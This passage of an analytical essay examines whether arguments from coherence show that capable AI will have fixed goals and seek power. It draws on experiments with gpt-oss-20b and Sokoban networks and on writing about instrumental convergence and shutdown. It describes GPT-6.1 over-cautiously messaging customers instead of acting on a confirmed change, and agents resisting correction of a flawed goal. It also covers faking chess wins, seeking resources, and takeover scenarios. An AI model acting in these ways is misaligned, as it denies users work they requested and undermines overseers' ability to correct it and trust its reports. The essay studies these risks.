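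The values also don't predict the model's choices very well. In states that Okcu and colleagues left out of the fitting, the values predicted 29.2% of actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. They fitted separate values for the two conditions, so some of the fall in R may come from measuring it with different values.

The loss of certainty is also open to doubt. The probes read only the last few tokens before the answer, and the model may have kept the information elsewhere or in another form. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model about its surroundings while it was reasoning, its answers became slightly more certain around the point where it chose an action.

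Three decisions give simpler evidence, because they don't depend on inferred values. In each, the agent walked into a wall, although when asked separately it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This is about as close as these experiments come to Broome's man on the windowsill. Three cases are very few, though, and the question about the wall may have led the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it chose.

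Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred action as it reasoned. The preference changed 682 times, and only 14 of these changes coincided with an answer about nearby walls, the key or the door going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all of these answers stayed right. But an agent can know which neighbouring squares are walls without knowing which way leads to the key, so many of these changes may have been route-planning mistakes.

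### Changing the reasoning and changing the network

The interventions show more directly what controls the action. Okcu and colleagues paired the model's reasoning from one decision with the grid from another. The model then gave the action that matched the substituted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the action it had originally chosen for that grid 13% to 17%.

Adding one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move often made that choice the model's most probable action. This always happened when the model had been giving its eventual action a probability below 70%. When that probability was 95% or above, the added sentence still worked 62.5% of the time, whereas a neutral sentence changed the most probable action in under 10% of cases.

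The model gpt-oss-20b has a dynamic that turns conclusions into actions, which Yudkowsky's fuzzle-believing mind lacked. If anything, it acts on conclusions too readily, since it will act on one that someone else has inserted into its reasoning.

Editing the network's internal activity had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues chose a place near the end of the reasoning where a probe could predict quite well how settled the model's decision was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random pattern did. Replacing all the activity in that place with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Other edits might do better, but evidently a probe can read information from a part of a network that gives us little control over what the network does.

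The model also tends to settle on an action long before it states one. Its preference typically stabilised about halfway through the reasoning, and when it eventually wrote down a clear choice, it usually did so around 500 tokens later. This timing alone doesn't show how the model arrives at the action. Researchers have made more progress on that question in much smaller networks.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

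In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to push boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible. Several groups have studied a type of recurrent network (one that feeds its earlier activity back into itself) that learns the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that one such network represents a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead, and that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute.

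In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the agent acts on its plan. They used puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the agent's internal activity to mark the squares on the short route as "never going here" and the start of the long route as the way to go. When they edited the last layer's plan for the agent's own path, the agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle 98.8% of the time. When they edited the plan for a box's path, it did so 80.6% of the time. Random edits of the same size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

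So these edits control the agent in a way that the edits to gpt-oss-20b did not. They also change how the agent pursues its goal without changing the goal, since it still gets every box onto a target. But a plan is the output of an optimizer, so to show that the goal and the procedure are separate, we would also need to know what produces the plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this for a similar network. The network keeps its plans in grids of activity laid out like the board, where strong activity on a square means, for example, "push the box right from here". It builds a plan roughly as follows.

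1. It marks the squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks into paths, a few squares at a time, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative activity. This spreads back along the path and erases it, so that another path can grow.
4. If two paths need different moves from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

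They checked the third step by making the activity at a wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They also changed the planning procedure by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but with this change it could maintain longer plans and solved a 40 by 40 board. The change made the network better at getting boxes onto targets and left that objective the same.

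This is much stronger evidence of a learned optimizer than the small networks that imitated steepest descent, because those networks could have been bare policies. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning.

However, the goal and the procedure aren't fully separate. During training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so it learned to prefer short routes. Longer paths don't have weaker activity, as they would if the network stored this preference as part of each path's value. Short paths win because all paths grow at about the same speed and the short ones connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

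So the reward function's penalty for each step has ended up in the optimizer. If an engineer gave a different planner the values the network assigns to paths, the preference for short routes would be lost. That preference would look like part of the goal to someone watching the agent play.

### What would count as a separable objective

An objective is separable if we can find the part of a system that holds it, change that part, and get an agent that pursues the new goal about as capably as it pursued the old one. The agent should also pursue the new goal in situations we didn't use to find the part. Changing the rest of the system should affect how well the agent pursues its goal, without changing the goal.

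The greedy planner in the small game passes easily, because we can edit its table without changing its code, or keep the table and switch to the two-step planner.

The Sokoban experiments cover only part of this test. Bush and colleagues changed the plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planner. Changing the goal would mean making the network use the same path-building for something else, such as gathering the boxes in a corner. An obvious approach is to give an ordinary square the internal signal for a target, since the network builds paths backwards from targets. But if the agent then pushed a box to that square, we might only have misled it about where the targets are. In a network built for one task, it can be hard to tell whether an edit has changed a goal or a belief.

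A language model's goal seems easier to change, because it is usually in the prompt. The systems that Li and colleagues tested worked on thousands of different goals without changes to their weights. However, when the researchers edited the policy that an agent was supposed to follow, the models read the change correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases.

The prompt doesn't contain everything a model pursues, either. In the customer service tasks, the right step was often to make a change that the customer had just confirmed. In 16.7% of these cases, GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer instead, while four of the other systems did so in 2.8% to 7.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to a preference for caution, since GPT-6.1 had usually read the situation correctly. All the systems had the same instructions, so the extra caution must have come from GPT-6.1 itself.

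These experiments don't isolate an objective inside a trained network that passes the whole test. A prompt passes part of the test, because changing the prompt often redirects the model. But GPT-6.1 would probably still be cautious if someone gave it a new goal, and a Sokoban network that learned to gather its boxes in a corner would probably still take the shortest route there.

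## What is left of arguments from coherence to AI goals

An engineer can swap the greedy planner's table for another in seconds, but researchers haven't yet found anything so convenient inside a trained network. One well-known argument about the dangers of AI avoids this problem by not looking inside. It infers what an AI will want from how capable it is:

1. Capable AI will be coherent.
2. A coherent AI acts as if it were maximizing a single fixed utility function.
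3. Most utility functions give an AI reason to keep itself running, gather resources and keep its utility function unchanged.
4. So a capable AI will come into conflict with people, who need some of the same resources and may want to switch it off or change it.

Grace reconstructs a similar argument, without endorsing it, as the one Shah was attacking.

The claim that capable AI will be coherent is mainly about the optimizer, because a utility function ranks outcomes consistently whatever numbers it assigns to them. Losses may push an agent's procedures towards coherence, but AI Impacts concludes only that this pressure is greater than zero.

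Saying that an AI acts as if it maximizes a single fixed utility function is partly a choice about how to describe it. Shah showed that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so "acts as if" rules out almost nothing. Requiring the function to stay fixed does rule something out, but that requirement doesn't follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, whose axioms concern an agent's preferences at one time. A robot could satisfy these axioms with one set of preferences on Monday and a different set on Tuesday.

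The claim about self-preservation and resources depends on both the objective and the optimizer. More battery power has to help achieve the robot's objective, and the robot has to be able to work that out. The final step also depends on how powerful the AI is and what people do about it.

### What random goals have in common

Instrumental convergence is the idea that certain goals help with almost any other goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains its appeal. We may be able to predict some of an agent's intermediate goals without knowing anything about its final goals, the things it values for their own sake, as long as it is minimally rational about means.

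Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests the idea by supposing that an agent's basic desires are random. Random desires can still produce a pattern, as in the small game, where going left leads to one ending and going right leads to a choice between two. Suppose an agent ignores the points, and its utility for each of the three endings is a random number between 0 and 1. The best ending will be on the right two-thirds of the time, and an agent that looks two steps ahead will go right whenever it is.

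The pattern disappears if we give the same random desires to a greedy planner. It goes left every time, because the ending on the left has some value now and going right has none until later. So an agent tends to keep its options open only if it has foresight as well as suitable desires.

Alex Turner and colleagues have proved general theorems about agents' tendency to keep their options open, and Gallow also finds that agents may favour doing so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this tendency falls well short of catastrophe, since people like to keep their options open too. An argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that an agent would value its options enough to disempower humanity for them.

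The small game shows how much the strength of the preference matters. If going right carried a penalty of 0.5, half the distance between the worst possible ending and the best, only about 21% of the two-step agents would still go right. We can't tell how much an agent would give up for power until we know what it wants and what it would count as getting what it wants.

Agents may also have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers and 20 for shutting down when its operator asks. If the operator asks when it has five parcels left, staying on to deliver them would earn it 5 points but forfeit 20. The robot would shut down, even though staying on would help with its goal of delivering parcels.

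### Three ways to value a changed future

Omohundro argued that an agent will protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would work against the present ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this is true of only some optimizers.

In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the utility function that the agent will use from the next step onwards. The agent can pick any function it likes, which exaggerates what a real machine could do. They compare three types of agent:

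- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, and assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, even if it changes itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present function, but predicts that a changed version of itself would act on the changed function.

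Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose it has three games left, scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and wins 80% of its games when it tries. After the switch it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it would play at random and lose every game.

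| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 2.4 | 3 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 2.4 | 2.4 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 2.4 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects three perfect scores. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 80% of its games whether or not it switches, so it might switch by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win if it switched.

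All three agents start with the same utility function and would play the same chess without the bug. Each also ranks its two options consistently. So we can know that an agent is coherent and what its utility function is without knowing whether it will protect that function.

The hedonistic agent would still change its utility function if we added a huge penalty to that function for ever changing it, because the agent scores the switch with the new function, which returns 1 and contains no penalty. The penalty would stop the ignorant agent, which scores the switch with the function it already has. Everitt and colleagues mention a penalty for self-modification as an easy safeguard, although their realistic agent doesn't need one. This is close to Achilles' problem with the Tortoise. An objective can contain the instruction "keep this objective", but the instruction works only if the optimizer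 already uses the present objective to judge the change.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its own utility function, every later version of it will also act optimally by that original function, at least in the situations it reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. It may also hack the chess program to report wins that never happened, because that would change what the agent sees without changing its utility function.

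Realistic agents have drawbacks for their designers. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the agent to learn its goals gradually, it may prefer to stop learning and keep the goals it started with.

Even a realistic agent may sometimes have reason to change its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the rest of the world doesn't react when the agent changes itself.

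### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. This will take two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal. So she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

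In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replies that pressing the button is itself a means. When Marian decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. One of the paper's authors answers that an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still consider that goal's failure irrelevant in a future where it no longer has the goal. The author accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and denies only that giving it up is irrational.

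The critic seems right about goals as most people have them. If Finlay is correct, wanting the wall to be blue means being motivated to make it blue, and the button helps with that. Marian wants a blue wall, and she won't get one just by avoiding failure by the standard of whatever goal she has at the time. But someone could build an agent that cares only about failures it will mind when they happen, and that agent would have no reason to press the button. So the dispute is largely about which kind of optimizer we mean when we say an agent has a goal.

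Some commenters compared the paper's argument to the hedonistic agent. The comparison isn't exact, because the hedonistic agent wants an easier goal, whereas Southan, Ward and Semler don't predict that an AI would change its goals.

### Why assume a fixed goal?

A realistic agent protects the goal it has, but this doesn't explain why it would have a single fixed goal. People became far more capable than other apes without one. They plan carefully to catch a train or win an election, and their ability to plan works equally well for either. No further goal has to direct all this planning. If AI systems turn out like this, they might be open to persuasion and allow their values to change.

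The pseudonymous blog post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (DragonGod, 2023) develops this objection. It defines a strongly coherent system as one whose final goals never change. More formally, we can predict such a system's decisions well by assuming that it maximizes the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod doubts that training will produce such systems, and says that much of the safety research about them may not apply to powerful AI.

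The main evidence comes from animals. Mammals play, feel fear and make friends, presumably because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. But they seem to value play and friendship for their own sake, so selection for a single result has produced animals with many values. DragonGod prefers shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of values as influences on decisions. In this account, particular situations activate these influences, and rewards strengthen or weaken them. DragonGod describes the post's conclusions as speculation and calls for experiments on whether systems become more coherent as they get larger or train for longer.

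An agent can have many values and still be coherent, because a utility function can add up scores for play, safety and friendship, just as the engineer added up minutes, battery and risk for the delivery robot. The difficulty for strong coherence is that the weights on these values seem to change with the situation and over time.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar objection to stories in which one overriding goal determines everything an AI does. It argues that agents with many values need to compromise and sometimes choose at random. It adds that language models succeed because they adapt to context, and that their answers to different prompts may imply inconsistent values.

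A model that argues for a tax in one conversation and against it in another may be consistently following its prompts, so the contradiction is weaker evidence of conflicting values than it looks. Similarly, a locksmith who opens doors for some customers and fits stronger locks for others doesn't have conflicting values, because he is consistently doing what customers pay for. It would be better evidence of inconsistency if the model's apparent values changed when someone altered an irrelevant detail and left the task the same.

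### Could competing goals settle into one?

Defenders of the original argument reply that an agent with changing goals would be in conflict with itself and have reason to end the conflict. Suppose a warehouse robot has a day routine whose goal is to have all 12 crates in the north shed, and a night routine whose goal is to have them in the south shed. The robot begins each shift by carrying every crate across the yard.

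Each shed holds an average of six crates over day and night. If the two routines agreed to leave six crates in each shed permanently, they would get the same average without any carrying. The robot could then use the spare battery power for something that serves both routines' goals. From then on, it would behave as if it had a single stable goal. Alternatively, the day routine might delete the night routine, leaving the robot with the day routine's goal.

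But this assumes that each routine cares where the crates are at all hours. If the day routine cares only about the day, it now gets all 12 crates during those hours and would get only six under the agreement. The night routine is in the same position, so neither has a reason to compromise. Even if both cared about all 24 hours, they would have to foresee the conflict and find some way to bind each other.

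A compromise need not produce a strongly coherent agent either. One commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* expects an agent's values to stop interfering with each other, at least where it cares a lot about the result, but doubts that the agent would want to become a maximizer of one overall utility function, because this would go against its existing preferences. DragonGod similarly asks whether readers would take a pill that made them maximize a simple utility function, and most people probably wouldn't.

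### Where the missing premise comes from

Another reply is that coherence arguments were never supposed to show what goals an AI has. In the comments on *Foom and Doom 2*, a post about the difficulty of aligning AI, one reader points out that Yudkowsky usually states a character's goals before he tests the character's coherence. For example, he says that a hospital administrator cares only about the number of lives saved. The reader says we need other evidence to narrow down an advanced AI's goals, such as its usefulness on certain tasks and its ability to get around many kinds of obstacle. On this view, coherence arguments justify modelling the AI as an agent that maximizes expected utility only after we have that evidence.

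The post makes much the same point about utility maximizers as Shah does, but differs on whether Yudkowsky's writing makes it clear. If the reader is right, the coherence arguments still hold, but they can't be our reason for thinking that an AI will seek resources or resist being switched off.

Two perfectly coherent AIs can behave very differently because of a small difference in their objectives. *Foom and Doom 2* describes an AI that wants a particular person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock that person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand the power over much later. An AI that wanted the same person to stay in power the whole time would have to leave them in charge.

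The strongest reply today is that training favours agents whose choices depend on what those choices will bring about. Developers train AI agents on long tasks and reward them for results, such as a program that passes its tests. Coherence arguments lack the premise that agents choose this way. As Shah argued, such a premise has to come from facts about how people build AI, but it seems to be true of many agents now, so the example of the twitching robot is not enough to dismiss the argument.

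Still, training a model on results doesn't necessarily give it a single fixed goal. A model can earn rewards on thousands of different tasks by being good at bringing about whatever result each task requires, without wanting some further result in all of them. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant in a discussion suggests that a model may learn to combine humanlike tactics effectively without reasoning about every possible way to reach a goal. If nothing in its training involved getting control of more computer chips, it might never think of doing so. It would pursue results competently within a certain range of situations and might behave quite differently outside it.

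It is unclear how wide that range will become. As tasks get longer and more varied, a model will more often need money, computing power or access to other systems, and it will get more practice at obtaining them.

### Whether an incoherent AI would be safer

An incoherent AI is not necessarily safe, even if coherence is what makes AI dangerous. People use "coherence" both for consistency among a system's parts and for the ability to direct many actions at one task, and an AI can have the second without much of the first. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of arguments that AI will take over, draws a related distinction between goal-directedness, which it defines in terms of internal coherence and flexible behaviour, and planning by consequences.

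Suppose an AI agent takes paid jobs from anyone. On Monday, a criminal hires it to break into a hospital's computers, and on Tuesday, the hospital hires it to repair them. The agent has no stable preference about whether the computers work. It undoes its own work on Tuesday, but patients may already have been harmed on Monday night.

Suppose the break-in takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 13% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed in about 82%. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the agent has consistent preferences about hospitals, pizza or anything else outside the job. By contrast, an agent with a single unchanging desire to break in, but only a 90% chance of getting each step right, would succeed less than once in a billion attempts. (Real agents can notice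 and correct some of their mistakes, so all three would do better than this.)

The Monday job does require some consistency. If the agent kept undoing its steps, like the delivery robot that circles the depot, it would never get in. So its actions have to be consistent with each other for as long as the task lasts, but not with what it does on other tasks or at other times.

Incoherence therefore protects more against some dangers than others. An AI whose goals changed every week would be badly suited to a thirty-year plan, and the best-known stories about AI takeover often involve long plans. But such changes would give no protection against an attack that takes an afternoon.

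Resources remain useful to an agent even if its goals change. An agent that wants paperclips this week and cakes next week can use money in both weeks, so it may seek money whenever that would serve its current goal. Changing goals can also cause problems of their own, because people who carefully checked a system's goals in January might know little about them by June. A commenter in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* notes that Dan Hendrycks, in a paper on AI risk, does not assume that AI will preserve its goals and discusses how dangerous goal drift could be.

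An incoherent AI could also build a coherent one. A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* raises this objection, noting that people have changeable values and are building new kinds of AI. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a capable utility maximizer, and that the only processes we have for producing sophisticated intelligent systems, such as training, don't yield utility maximizers. The commenter answers that people or AI systems may learn how to design one within a few years, and that anyone can put a capable mind inside a loop that proposes plans, scores them and carries out the best.

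This kind of loop is easy to write. The chess networks, for example, use a one-line rule to pick moves. The hard part is getting good enough plans and scores from the mind inside the loop. The mind must be capable to produce them, but it could be capable without being coherent across all its values.

An AI may also build a successor that lacks its scruples. In the comments on *Foom and Doom 2*, one reader contrasts an AI that objects to personally committing murder with an AI that wants more people to live. The second AI would want its successor to share its goal, because that would save lives. The first might build a successor with no objection to murder, since it wouldn't be doing the killing. The reader compares it to someone who can't stand picking up insects but is happy for somebody else to do it.

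Another commenter replies that people who really value integrity don't look for such loopholes. If someone asked them to build an honest successor that didn't take power from people, they would try to do it properly or say that they wouldn't do it. The first commenter accepts that an AI with this kind of integrity, given those instructions, would pass its scruples on to its successor.
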